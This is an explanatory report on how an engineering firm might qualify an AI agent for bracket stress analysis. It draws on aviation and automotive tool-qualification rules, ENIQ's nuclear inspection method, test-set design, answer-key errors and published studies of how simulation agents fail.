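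The remaining option is for the firm to test the agent in its own environment with its own settings, but it needs a specification to test against. For a compiler, the specification is the language standard, and Bagnara estimates that a good test suite contains tens of thousands of tests. No comparable document defines the correct reading of every engineering drawing, so the firm has to write its own specification for a scope of work narrow enough to describe.

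Standards bodies are starting to address AI tools directly. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing aviation principle to AI. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

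An international technical report, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that as a model keeps improving, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the test evidence. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft series has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as due at the end of 2026.

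*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that the rules for airborne software assume that engineers can trace each behaviour to a written requirement and that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of a language model. Zietsman suggests applying the rules to the agent's written instructions instead, since these stay fixed and people can review them. The paper promotes Zietsman's own scheme for doing this. Reviewing the instructions is sensible, but an agent with perfect instructions can still misread a drawing.

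Under DO-330, as Zietsman summarises it, the user has to requalify a tool that changes, although an analysis of the change can show which earlier evidence still counts. If only the tool's environment changes, the user has to show that the new environment is equivalent. A new version of the language model would count as a change to the tool. For a firm with an automated set of test problems, repeating the tests might take a day or two, so frequent new versions would mean extra work, but a manageable amount.

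*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how much scrutiny a language model needs. The framework rates each use by its impact and by the model's autonomy, which the paper compares with the severity and controllability of a hazard in ISO 26262. The bracket agent has a high impact because its report affects whether a part is safe. If it works under an engineer's supervision, its autonomy is at the third of four levels. Without supervision, it would be at the fourth level and in the highest risk class, which requires comprehensive validation and a fallback. The framework helps a firm rank its uses of AI, but it doesn't specify which tests would be sufficient.

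Several proposals rely on checking the model's output instead of qualifying the model. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes that AI tools write code and tests for cars, that each tool be classified under ISO 26262, and that conventional programs check the tools' output. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* describes automated checks that screen a model's code before a human reviews it, and lists common faults for the reviewer to look for. The study used models that are now old, so its list may be out of date.

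This approach suits software better than it suits stress analysis. A program can check whether code compiles and passes a set of tests, but it is much harder to check automatically whether an agent has understood which way a pump pulls on a bracket.

Vendors disagree about how far the current rules can apply to AI tools. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) use ISO 26262 to classify an AI tool that reviews software requirements. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, doubts that an AI tool can earn credit towards certification without human involvement. Charrier asks how developers trained the AI and whether anyone can estimate its error rates or explain its decisions, and concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

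A firm can therefore use a language model under the automotive rule today if independent checks reliably catch its errors. Without such checks, the firm might still qualify a fixed configuration of the model through testing, but it would have to persuade an assessor that the specification and tests were adequate. The more demanding aviation levels are even harder to meet because they also require evidence about how the tool was developed.

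It may still be possible to qualify a system whose answers are unpredictable. Human inspectors also vary from person to person and from day to day, and the nuclear industry has a method for qualifying them.

### How the nuclear industry qualifies an inspection

Nuclear plant operators look for cracks in pipes and pressure vessels without cutting them open. An inspector often moves an ultrasonic probe over a weld and interprets the echoes. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) has published a method for deciding whether such an inspection is good enough, and the current edition is the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026).

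The plant operator begins by describing the component, the defects the inspection must find and the performance it must achieve. If nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects, ENIQ considers qualification impossible. An independent qualification body then assesses the evidence. This body can be an outside organisation, an independent part of the operator's company or a panel set up for that particular qualification.

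Realistic test pieces are expensive and can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. ENIQ therefore combines trials with a **technical justification**, a written argument that the inspection can meet its requirements. The argument may draw on physics, computer models, laboratory studies and experience in real plants.

Suppose a crack becomes harder to detect as it tilts, because more of the sound bounces away from the probe. Inspectors who reliably find cracks at the steepest possible tilt should also find less tilted ones, so a test can use a few hard flaws instead of many easier ones. The justification also identifies the properties that strongly affect the result, such as the thickness of the metal, and gives a range for each. The qualification is valid only within those ranges.

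Trials are either open or blind. In an open trial, the inspectors know where the flaws are and have to explain their results in detail. This helps establish whether the procedure and equipment can work. In a blind trial, the inspectors don't know how many flaws there are, where they are or what they look like. This is a more realistic test of whether people will find flaws in a plant.

A blind trial is only useful if nobody can pass it by some other means. ENIQ's precautions include the following:

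- Staff hide the identification marks on test pieces, so that inspectors can't recognise a piece they have seen before.
- Drawings and records of the flaws stay locked away, and only authorised staff can see them.
- An invigilator watches throughout, and nobody may take data away, including data in the memory of an instrument.
- Pieces that inspectors have practised on can't appear in a blind trial.
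- The pieces have enough flawed and flawless areas to reduce the influence of luck.
- If staff will reuse the pieces, inspectors may learn their overall score afterwards but not where the flaws were.

These precautions matter for agents too, since a language model may have encountered a published test problem during its training.

### Inspections that use machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts the method to software that learns to recognise flaws from examples. It considers four ways of using the software:

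1. A person analyses all the data, and the software separately screens the same data as a second opinion.
2. A person analyses all the data, and the software highlights areas that look suspicious.
3. A person analyses only the areas that the software has marked.
4. The software does the whole analysis alone.

ENIQ concludes that the software needs qualification in all four cases. The last two clearly require it because only the software examines some or all of the data. In the first, a person still does the full analysis, but ENIQ points out that the software's results could influence that person even if the two analyses are supposed to be independent. The same influence is possible when the software highlights suspicious areas, although the person remains responsible for the result.

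This differs from the rules for software tools, under which good enough checks make qualification unnecessary, because the checks are of a different kind. A weak bracket bends in a test rig whatever the agent predicted, but an engineer who has just read a reassuring report may be less likely to look for a mistake. ENIQ doesn't measure how strong this effect is. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) also identifies over-reliance as a risk when engineers use language models, as well as the opposite risk, rejecting useful output without good reason.

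The bracket firm can make its engineer's review more independent by having the engineer do the hand calculation and write down the result before opening the agent's report.

ENIQ makes several other recommendations for machine learning:

**The software has to stop learning before qualification and must not change during or after it.** ENIQ mentions that a second copy could keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors couldn't use its results until it became part of the next qualified version. The bracket firm could similarly keep its qualified agent fixed while testing a newer language model on old jobs. It would also have to freeze any notes the agent keeps between jobs, because adding to them changes the agent even if the language model stays the same.

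For ordinary inspections, ENIQ prefers open trials of the procedure and equipment. When an inspection uses machine learning, the operator matters less, so ENIQ recommends a single blind trial that tests everything at once. The software must have no earlier information about the trial data. This guards against overfitting, in which software does well on examples it has seen but fails on new ones. Developers therefore need separate data for training the software, monitoring its progress and qualifying it.

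**The trial should include flaws that are hard to find.** Some should be hard for physical reasons, as in any other trial. Others should be of types that were rare in the training data, which may be hard for the software but easy for a person. The trial can also include flaws smaller than the inspection has to find. The software doesn't fail for missing one of these, but the results show how much margin it has.

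Qualification criteria can be strict, such as requiring the software to detect every flaw at or above a target size. If the target is a crack 5 mm deep, software that misses a 3 mm crack can still pass, but software that misses a single 6 mm crack fails. The criteria can also limit errors in a flaw's measured size and position. ENIQ suggests tracking false alarms as well, since an increase may be an early sign that the software is getting worse.

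The bracket firm could similarly require its agent to flag every test bracket in which the true stress exceeds the allowable stress by 10% or more. The firm would use brackets closer to the limit to measure the agent's margin, but not to decide whether it passes.

ENIQ expects machine learning software to be highly repeatable, so that its performance in the trial will continue unchanged in real inspections. This is reasonable for frozen software that classifies ultrasonic signals, which normally treats the same signal the same way every time, but it doesn't transfer easily to agents. An agent is less consistent, so the firm needs to run each test problem more than once.

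A few hard problems also can't stand in for many easy ones. Physics explains why a tilted crack is harder to detect than one that faces the probe, but no similar theory explains which brackets are hard for a language model, and the firm doesn't know which kinds of drawing were rare in the model's training data. An agent might correctly analyse a curved bracket with three loads and then fail on a flat one because of an oddly worded note. ENIQ acknowledges that the case for machine learning will rest more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. For an agent, it has to rest almost entirely on experiments, which need to include easy problems as well as hard ones.

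### What changed in 2026

ENIQ published the fifth issue of its general method in April 2026. Most of the changes reorganise the text, but the issue also adds a section on forming the qualification body, a subsection on the information the plant operator provides, and a diagram of an example qualification.

The new issue also adds the 2021 machine learning practice to its list of recommended practices, but doesn't revise it or add anything on language models. That practice was written for software that learns from labelled inspection data, so anyone who applies it to an agent is still working by analogy.

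### People, procedure and equipment

An inspection can miss a crack because the probe is unsuitable, the written procedure leaves out a step or the inspector misreads an echo. ENIQ therefore treats equipment, procedure and personnel as parts of one system. It recommends testing the personnel separately from the equipment and procedure to help locate any weakness, but a blind trial can also test whether all three work together.

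An agent's solver and meshing program are equipment, and its written instructions are a procedure. Its language model does part of an inspector's job, because it has to interpret unclear information and decide what to do next.

It can be hard to tell which part of an agent caused an error. Suppose a drawing gives the material only as "7075" and the agent assumes the T6 temper without asking. The instructions may not cover missing tempers, or the language model may not have followed them. The firm can find out by reading the instructions, adding a clear rule if there isn't one, and running the same problem several more times. If the agent then asks about the temper every time, the instructions were probably at fault. If it still guesses, better instructions may not be enough.

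ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't fully describe the decision steps, because the result could then depend too much on the expert who carries it out. An agent whose only instruction is "analyse this bracket" would fail that requirement. The firm can improve the procedure by specifying what the agent should do when the material's temper is missing, how to treat stress at a sharp corner, and when to stop and ask for help. The agent will still need some judgement, because instructions can't cover every variation in the input, such as all the ways of drawing an arrow.

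The engineer who reviews the reports is also part of the system. ENIQ's example process for machine learning includes a blind qualification for human analysts as well as one for the software. The bracket firm could run a similar test by mixing a few reports with known errors into a batch of correct ones and counting how many the engineer catches. If the engineer approves the bracket with a reported stress of 10 MPa, the firm has good reason to keep its error detection rating at TD3.

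## Which test problems represent the new work?

### Success at a neighbouring task

An agent that is good at one kind of technical work can be poor at a closely related kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

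The figures come from the researchers' real work, not from a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains the method. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. OpenAI had updated its methodology by November, so some of these details may have changed.

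The gap is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the kind of work, because researchers choose what to give the agents and may hand over easy monitoring jobs and difficult coding jobs. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also overstate the success of an agent whose mistakes are hard to see. In stress analysis, for example, an unnoticed wrong result would either count as a success or be left out of the figures.

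Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, testing agents on OpenFOAM, a free program that simulates the flow of liquids and gases. Nine of the tasks were close variants of the program's own tutorials and mostly required changing a few settings. An agent running on the language model MiniMax-M2.1 completed four of them. When the researchers told it to copy the nearest tutorial and use the error logs to fix problems, it completed all nine.

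The same agent, with the same instructions, then attempted four flows around an obstacle such as a cylinder. This time it had to create the mesh itself, and only one of the four meshes was usable. Two left out the obstacle. For the third unusable mesh, the agent copied a tutorial mesh for an off-centre cylinder and didn't move the cylinder to the position given in the task.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, completed all four obstacle flows. Both models are now old, so current agents may not make these mistakes. But the first agent's nine successes gave no sign that it would fail three of the next four tasks. The obstacle flows were all two-dimensional, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-5.2 would mesh a three-dimensional part. Xiao and colleagues ran each case only once and counted it as complete if the simulation reached the required end time.

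### Published tests of simulation agents

A firm would save a lot of work if it could use a published benchmark instead of writing its own test problems. The agent that Lei and colleagues built attempted six problems three times each, in separate sessions, and passed 16 of the 18 runs. Three of the problems came from NAFEMS, an engineering association that publishes simulation problems with reference answers. One came from the manual of the solver Abaqus, and two from FEABench, a benchmark written for AI agents. A run passed if one number, such as the stress at a named point, was within 10% of the published answer.

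One of the six problems involves an L-shaped bracket that buckles sideways. The agent passed all three runs, but its reviewer had to correct it three or four times in each. On a tapered beam that bends under its own weight, the agent also passed all three runs and needed no corrections. The pass rates are identical, but the agent might have failed the bracket problem without its reviewer.

In each of the six problems, the agent has to find a single quantity named in the problem statement. It never has to determine whether a part is strong enough, which is what the bracket firm needs to know.

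The choice of problems can also make an agent look much better or worse. Lei and colleagues' agent passed both of its FEABench problems in all six runs. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested four general-purpose coding agents on 15 FEABench problems. The best two solved five each, also to within 10%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different models and solvers, and Lei and colleagues' agent had a reviewer. Still, a reader of only the first study could easily conclude that agents can solve nearly all of FEABench.

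One of Shi and Zhang's agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, solved 5 of the 15 FEABench problems but 106 of the 110 problems in FoamBench, which uses OpenFOAM. FoamBench's problems are variations on only 11 flows, adapted from OpenFOAM's tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial before starting. Without tutorials, it solved 89. The agent solved 79 problems when it could call OpenFOAM's tools only twice, which is enough for one attempt at making a mesh and running the solver. It needed up to ten calls to solve 106. The bracket firm should test its agent with the same reference material and number of attempts that it will have at work.

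An agent can often pass a benchmark without producing a correct result. Shi and Zhang describe ten benchmarks for simulation agents, and only FoamBench and FEABench compare the agent's numbers with a reference solution. The others only require the simulation to run to the end, or use a language model to judge it. On FoamBench, a language model's judgement and a strict numerical check differed by about 20 percentage points for some configurations. An agent that loads a bracket along its arm instead of across it would pass the weaker kind of test.

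Shi and Zhang also criticise the tasks because most are one-line descriptions, whereas a practising engineer consults manuals, looks for similar cases and adjusts the model after seeing the first results. Requirements also change during a real job. Only one of the ten benchmarks is described as coming from a real structural project, and it contains a single problem. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration only once, so a difference of one or two problems on a small benchmark may be due to chance.

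Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks generally favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate the longest task that AI models should complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. The estimate was 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents completed at that rate in the company's own work, and 41 times longer than the equivalent for Google. These ratios are rough because the estimate is an extrapolation, but they give good reason to expect lower scores on real jobs than on clear-cut benchmark tasks.

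Published benchmarks can help the firm rule out an agent that can't operate a solver, but the firm has to build its own test set to find out whether an agent can analyse its brackets.

### Describing the scope

The firm starts by listing the ways in which its jobs vary. An engineer can go through the last three years of bracket analyses and note what made each one different from the one before. The firm then sets a limit for each kind of variation:

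| What varies | Inside the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | One machined piece with a flat, L-shaped or ribbed arm, 4 to 12 mm thick | Welded parts and assemblies |
| Material | 6061-T6 or 7075-T6 aluminium, stated on the drawing | Other metals, plastics, unknown temper |
| Loads | One to three steady forces of up to 3,000 N each | Vibration, impact, heat |
| Supports | Two to four bolts | Glue, clamps |
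| Direction of the load | An arrow, a load table or a note on another sheet | Missing or contradictory |
| Question | Is the stress below the allowable value? | Will the bracket crack after ten million load cycles? |

Load direction has its own row because an agent may read it correctly from an arrow but not from a note on another sheet.

Wider limits make the scope more useful, but testing it takes more work. If nearly all the firm's arms are between 4 and 12 mm thick, it makes sense to leave the occasional 25 mm arm to an engineer. Otherwise the firm would have to find or invent enough thick brackets to test an ability it rarely needs.

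The list will always miss something. Perhaps a few old drawings are in inches, and nobody remembers them until the agent reads 2 inches as 2 mm. When a test reveals a variation like this, the firm should add it to the table and write more problems that include it.

### Sampling across the scope

Even a short list produces a lot of combinations. Four features with three possible values each make 3⁴, or 81, kinds of bracket. The firm probably can't test them all, but it can cover every *pair* of values with nine problems:

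| Problem | Arm | Forces | Bolts | Direction given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat | 1 | 2 | Arrow |
| 2 | Flat | 2 | 3 | Table |
| 3 | Flat | 3 | 4 | Note |
| 4 | L-shaped | 1 | 3 | Note |
| 5 | L-shaped | 2 | 4 | Arrow |
| 6 | L-shaped | 3 | 2 | Table |
| 7 | Ribbed | 1 | 4 | Table |
| 8 | Ribbed | 2 | 2 | Note |
| 9 | Ribbed | 3 | 3 | Arrow |

Software testers call this pairwise testing. It can reveal failures that occur only when two features appear together. For example, an agent might understand L-shaped brackets and notes on other sheets separately, but mistake which leg of the L a note refers to. Problem 4 could reveal that mistake. If the agent fails, the engineers can change one feature at a time to find the cause. The nine problems cover only a third of the possible combinations of three values, so a failure that requires three particular features could easily go unnoticed.

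These nine brackets are deliberately varied, so they don't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary work. Suppose 80% of the firm's jobs are flat brackets and 20% are ribbed, and the agent fails on 2% of the flat ones and 15% of the ribbed ones. Its expected failure rate would be 8.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6% in the firm's real work.

The firm can weight its results this way, or it can choose some past jobs at random. A random sample also includes variations nobody listed, such as drawings in inches, roughly as often as they occur. Either estimate applies only while the mix of jobs stays the same. OpenAI warns that part of its agents' improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At the bracket firm, engineers who come to trust the agent might start sending it the awkward jobs they don't want to do themselves.

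A random sample of past jobs will also contain very few weak brackets, because the firm normally finishes a job with a design that holds. If 38 of 40 archived brackets are strong enough, an agent that always reports "the bracket holds" gets 95% of the verdicts right. So the firm needs to add weak brackets to the test set.

Engineers can easily make test problems from archived linear analyses by changing the force in the documents, because stress is proportional to force. If an archived 7075-T6 bracket has a stress of 300 MPa under a force of 900 N, the stress under 1,800 N is 600 MPa, well above the yield strength of 503 MPa.

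### Difficult jobs and jobs to refuse

Some problems should be close to the limits of the scope, such as a 4 mm arm with three forces near 3,000 N. Others should look like a familiar job but differ in one important detail. One good test, based on the off-centre cylinder in Xiao and colleagues' study, is to move a bolt hole in a bracket the agent has seen before and check whether the agent updates the model or reuses the old one.

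The test set also needs jobs that the agent shouldn't finish. An engineer can delete the temper from a drawing, make the load table contradict an arrow on the drawing, or submit a bracket for a pump that vibrates. The agent should ask for the missing temper, point out the contradiction, or say that vibration is outside the scope. An agent that calculates a stress anyway fails the problem, even if it guesses the temper correctly.

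If every test drawing is incomplete, an agent could pass by asking about everything, which would make it useless. The firm should therefore pair each incomplete drawing with a complete version of the same job. To pass the pair, the agent has to ask about the incomplete drawing and finish the complete one without unnecessary questions.

### Keeping problems back

The engineers write and improve the agent's instructions while watching it work on sample jobs. Those jobs can't appear in the trial, just as nuclear inspectors can't be tested on pieces they have practised on. The firm therefore keeps a separate set of problems for the trial, which neither the agent nor the engineers see beforehand.

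Jobs from the same family should all go into either the practice set or the trial. If the archive contains ten versions of the same valve-block bracket and five go into each set, the agent can do well in the trial because its instructions already suit that bracket. Splitting FoamBench's 110 cases at random would cause the same problem, because most of its 11 flows would end up in both halves.

If the agent fails the trial and the engineers change its instructions in response, the problems from that trial become practice problems. The next trial needs some new test problems, so the firm should prepare more than it expects to use.

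### Three sources of problems

**Textbook cases** have answers that don't depend on anyone's simulation. For a simple arm, the firm can put new dimensions into the bending formula, 6FL/bh², so that the agent can't remember the answer from a published example. A force of 1,350 N across the thickness of an arm 73 mm long, 28 mm wide and 7 mm thick gives a stress of 431 MPa.

A correct answer to a textbook problem is good evidence that the agent can build a simple model, run the solver and read the right number. A wrong answer is a serious warning, because real brackets are harder. But a textbook problem gives the agent exactly the information it needs, so it can't show whether the agent would find the load on the third sheet of a drawing or notice that the temper is missing.

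**Past jobs** have the real drawings, with their odd notes and omissions. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, similarly builds its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. It found that models did better when they received more context. The bracket firm should therefore give the agent the files that the engineer had at the start of the job. If the folder also contains emails in which a customer later explained the load, the test will be too easy.

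Good results on a random sample of past jobs are weaker evidence about a new customer's brackets than about the kinds the firm has been making. The archived answers can also be wrong. If an engineer fixed the whole back face of a bracket in the analysis instead of its bolt holes, an agent that made the same mistake would match the archived answer.

The third source is **new jobs done in parallel**. The agent and an engineer analyse the same new bracket without seeing each other's work, and the firm uses only the engineer's result. The agent can't have seen the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. The agent also has to work from current drawings and with people who may take two days to reply to a question or change the load halfway through.

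Giving the agent the same new jobs as an engineer is the most realistic test, but it is slow. A firm that designs four brackets a month gets twelve problems in three months. If a feature occurs in 5% of jobs, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that none of the twelve has it. When the agent and the engineer disagree, someone has to find out who is right, perhaps by testing the bracket in a rig. Even when they agree, both may have misread an ambiguous note in the same way, so load-testing a few of those brackets would help reveal shared mistakes.

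### Faulty answer keys

An agent can fail a problem because the expected answer is wrong. In the airline tasks of tau-bench, a standard benchmark for customer service agents, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. A program then compares the database with the expected result. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors. If all 24 caused correct work to fail, a perfect agent would score 52%. A bad agent can also pass a problem by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the expected answer.

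Keys for stress analysis pose a further difficulty because sound models of the same part can differ by several per cent. In Lei and colleagues' study, the agent's results for the tapered beam were 7.1%, 7.0% and 7.8% above the published answer. Such a consistent difference looks more like a modelling choice than repeated mistakes, but the comparison alone can't show which value is more accurate. If the researchers had accepted only results within 5%, passes would have fallen from 16 to 12, and all three beam results would have failed. The bracket firm needs to know how accurate its keys are before it decides how closely the agent must match them.

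Some answer keys record a quantity that has no correct value. For example, an archived "peak stress" at a perfectly sharp inner corner depends on how fine a mesh the engineer used. The key should instead give the stress at a place where it converges as the mesh is refined, such as a stated distance from the corner.

The most reliable way to check an answer key is for a second engineer to analyse the job from the original drawing, without seeing the first result. If the two results differ by more than a few per cent, the engineers find out why before the agent attempts the problem. If an analysis takes half a day, checking thirty past jobs takes about fifteen days of an engineer's time. That is a lot of work, but the firm can reuse the checked problems to test later versions of the agent, as long as it keeps them secret.

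Some errors in the answer keys will survive until the trial, so the engineers should recheck the keys for a random sample of the problems the agent passes, as well as for those it fails. Suppose four of the forty keys are wrong. The agent solves two of those problems correctly but is marked as failing them. On the other two, its answers contain the same mistakes as the keys, so it passes. If the engineers recheck only the failures, they will correct the two errors that lowered the agent's score and miss the two that raised it.

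### The bracket agent's test set

The firm sets aside fifteen past jobs for practice and keeps the following problems for the trial. The numbers are illustrative, since the right number depends on how rare a failure the firm needs to detect.

| Group | Problems | Source of the answer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook arms with new dimensions | 6 | Formula | Stress close to the formula's value |
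| Past jobs chosen at random | 20 | Archived analysis, checked by a second engineer | Correct stress and verdict |
| Brackets covering every pair of features | 9 | Two engineers working separately | Correct stress and verdict |
| Past jobs with the load increased | 8 | Checked stress, scaled up with the load | Report that the bracket fails |
| Missing or contradictory information | 8 | The item that the engineer removed or changed | Ask about that item |
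| Jobs outside the scope | 5 | The written scope | Decline and explain why |
| New jobs done in parallel | 12 | An engineer's separate analysis, with some load tests | Correct stress and verdict, or a necessary question |

The twenty random jobs include the complete versions of the eight incomplete drawings, so the firm can see whether the agent asks for information only when it needs to. The firm runs the parallel jobs last because they take three months, and there is little point in starting them if the agent fails the first 56 problems.

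The firm should look at each group's results separately. Suppose the agent passes 49 of the first 56 problems, or 88%. The seven failures could be spread across most of the groups, with one or two in each. Alternatively, five of them could come from the eight incomplete drawings, where the agent guessed the missing information. In the second case, the firm could add a simple check that rejects any drawing without a temper or a load direction, then test the agent and the check together on new incomplete drawings.

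## How do engineering agents fail, and how can that be found out beforehand?

Engineers can look for an agent's weak points before running test problems by going through the job step by step and asking what could go wrong. The usual method is **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure and car and aircraft makers still use. The bracket firm can use it to decide which test problems to write and which failures to fix first.

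### The steps of the analysis

1. **List the steps of the task.** The bracket agent reads the drawing and load table, looks up the material, builds the shape and mesh, applies the loads and supports, runs the solver, reads the stresses and writes a report.
2. **List the ways each step can fail.** When it applies the supports, the agent could miss a bolt or hold a surface that is free to move in the real machine.
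3. **Write down the effect of each failure.** If the model is too stiff, the agent may pass a bracket that will bend.
4. **Find the likely cause.** Perhaps the drawing shows the bolts only in a side view, or the agent's instructions don't explain how to model them.
5. **Identify what would reveal the failure in time.** This could be an error message, an automatic check, an engineer's review or a load test.
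6. **Rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10.** Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. A high detection rating is bad: 1 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that nothing will.
7. **Act on the worst failures, then rate them again.** The firm can make a failure rarer by improving the agent's instructions, or easier to catch by adding a check.

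For a pump or a brake, engineers can base the occurrence rating on years of repair records. A new agent has no such records, so the firm's first ratings will be guesses based on published studies. The firm can replace them with ratings based on results from its own practice jobs and trial.

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Engineers traditionally multiplied the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and worked on the highest numbers first. Suppose the firm rates two failures of the bracket agent:

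| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong support hides a weak spot, and the bracket drops a pump | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| The agent reports a meaningless peak at a sharp corner, and the firm makes the bracket thicker than necessary | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |

The product puts the wasted metal ahead of the falling pump.

The well-known objection is that the ratings only show order. An effect rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. A fixed cut-off also gives people a reason to adjust the ratings. If the firm acts on every score above 100, it has to act on a failure rated 5, 5 and 5, which scores 125, but lowering two of the ratings by one point each brings the score down to 80.

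In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three ratings with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which engineers look up in a table. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The wrong support gets a high priority and the sharp corner a medium one. For a high priority, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough.

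The table still depends on people's ratings. If an optimistic engineer rates detection of the wrong support at 6 instead of 8, that failure's priority drops to medium. The firm therefore needs evidence of how its agent fails and which failures its checks catch.

### Four recurring failures

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) built an agent that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. Their paper, *Reliability by Architecture*, draws on earlier studies to identify four kinds of failure that recur when language models write or repair simulation inputs, and gives examples of each from their own work.

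**The simulator can't accept the input.** The language model wrote a correctly structured input file in 5 of 20 attempts without documentation or examples to follow, and in all 20 with them.

**The parts are valid, but they don't fit together or don't match the request.** None of those 20 well-structured files led to an acceptable simulation, even after ordinary code tidied them up. In all ten attempts at one problem, the starting pressure and temperature differed from those requested. When ordinary code, rather than the language model, calculated such values, all 20 attempts passed. The researchers had developed that code on the same two problems, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

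**A repair breaks something that worked.** In one case, the language model rewrote a whole input file to clear some warnings. The rewrite also removed the event that triggered the solver, so the simulator exited without calculating anything.

**A simulation can finish without anyone noticing that it is wrong.** In one case, an agent was asked to simulate injecting 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stopping and monitoring the site. The agent's files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The simulation still passed an automatic check that compared the amount injected with the amount stored underground, because the two matched even though the amount injected was wrong.

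All four could happen to the bracket agent. In the last case, a script might confirm that the forces at the bolts balance the load the agent applied, but they would also balance if the agent had applied half the load given on the drawing.

### How often each kind of failure happens

In *MDGYM*, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 problems in molecular dynamics, which simulates the movements of atoms. They compared each answer with a value from an expert's simulation. The best configuration solved 69% of the easy problems and 30% of both the medium and the hard ones. Vague problem descriptions probably don't explain the low scores, because five graduate students in the field each simulated ten of the systems, and all 95 of their values matched the expert's.

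The researchers then looked at what had gone wrong in the failed runs:

| Share of each model's failed runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectly written input | 30% | 43% | 30% | 59% |
| Agent gave up early | 15% | 4% | 25% | 18% |
| Wrong answer from an error-free run | 22% | 38% | 6% | 1% |
| Answer without a completed simulation behind it | 1% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

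The columns don't add up to 100% because a run could have several of these problems or fail for another reason, such as running out of time.

Silent failures (wrong answers from error-free runs) made up a larger share of the better models' failures, because those models got past the early errors that stopped the others. The difference is also large in absolute terms. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 85 of the 200 problems. If 22% of its roughly 115 failures were silent, it had about 25 silent failures. Qwen 3.8 27B failed on nearly all the problems, but only 1% of its failures, or about 2, were silent. Newer versions of Claude and GPT are now available, and their rates may differ. Still, a firm that switches to a better model should expect fewer failures overall, but not necessarily fewer silent ones.

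Knowing the subject did not prevent these failures. The same four models correctly answered 80% to 90% of multiple-choice questions about the benchmark's simulations. The bracket firm would therefore learn little by quizzing its agent on the theory of bending.

Kumar and colleagues also tested one step on its own. They gave two models correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the requested quantities. Both models succeeded on 72% of the problems. The bracket firm can test its agent the same way by giving it a correct stress file and asking only whether the bracket holds. If the agent gets that right but fails on complete jobs, the problem lies in an earlier step.

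Finite element studies provide less detail. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of general-purpose AI models that wrote scripts for the solver Abaqus. In 45% of the failures, the script defined a finite element model but didn't start the solver or didn't wait for it to finish. In 30%, it called functions that don't exist, and in 25%, it crashed the program by trying to delete a protected part of its data. These percentages cover the models used for comparison, not the paper's own agent.

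The percentages deserve little weight. Three of the four models in the comparison got full marks for starting and finishing the solver's job, which is hard to reconcile with the 45%. The researchers also took the categories from error logs, so they could find only failures that raise an error. None of the three categories covers a wrong load, yet the same four models scored between 0.30 and 0.39 out of 1 on a separate measure of whether the scripts contained the right loads. A firm that builds its list of failures from error logs will also miss failures that raise no error.

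### Completed runs and correct answers

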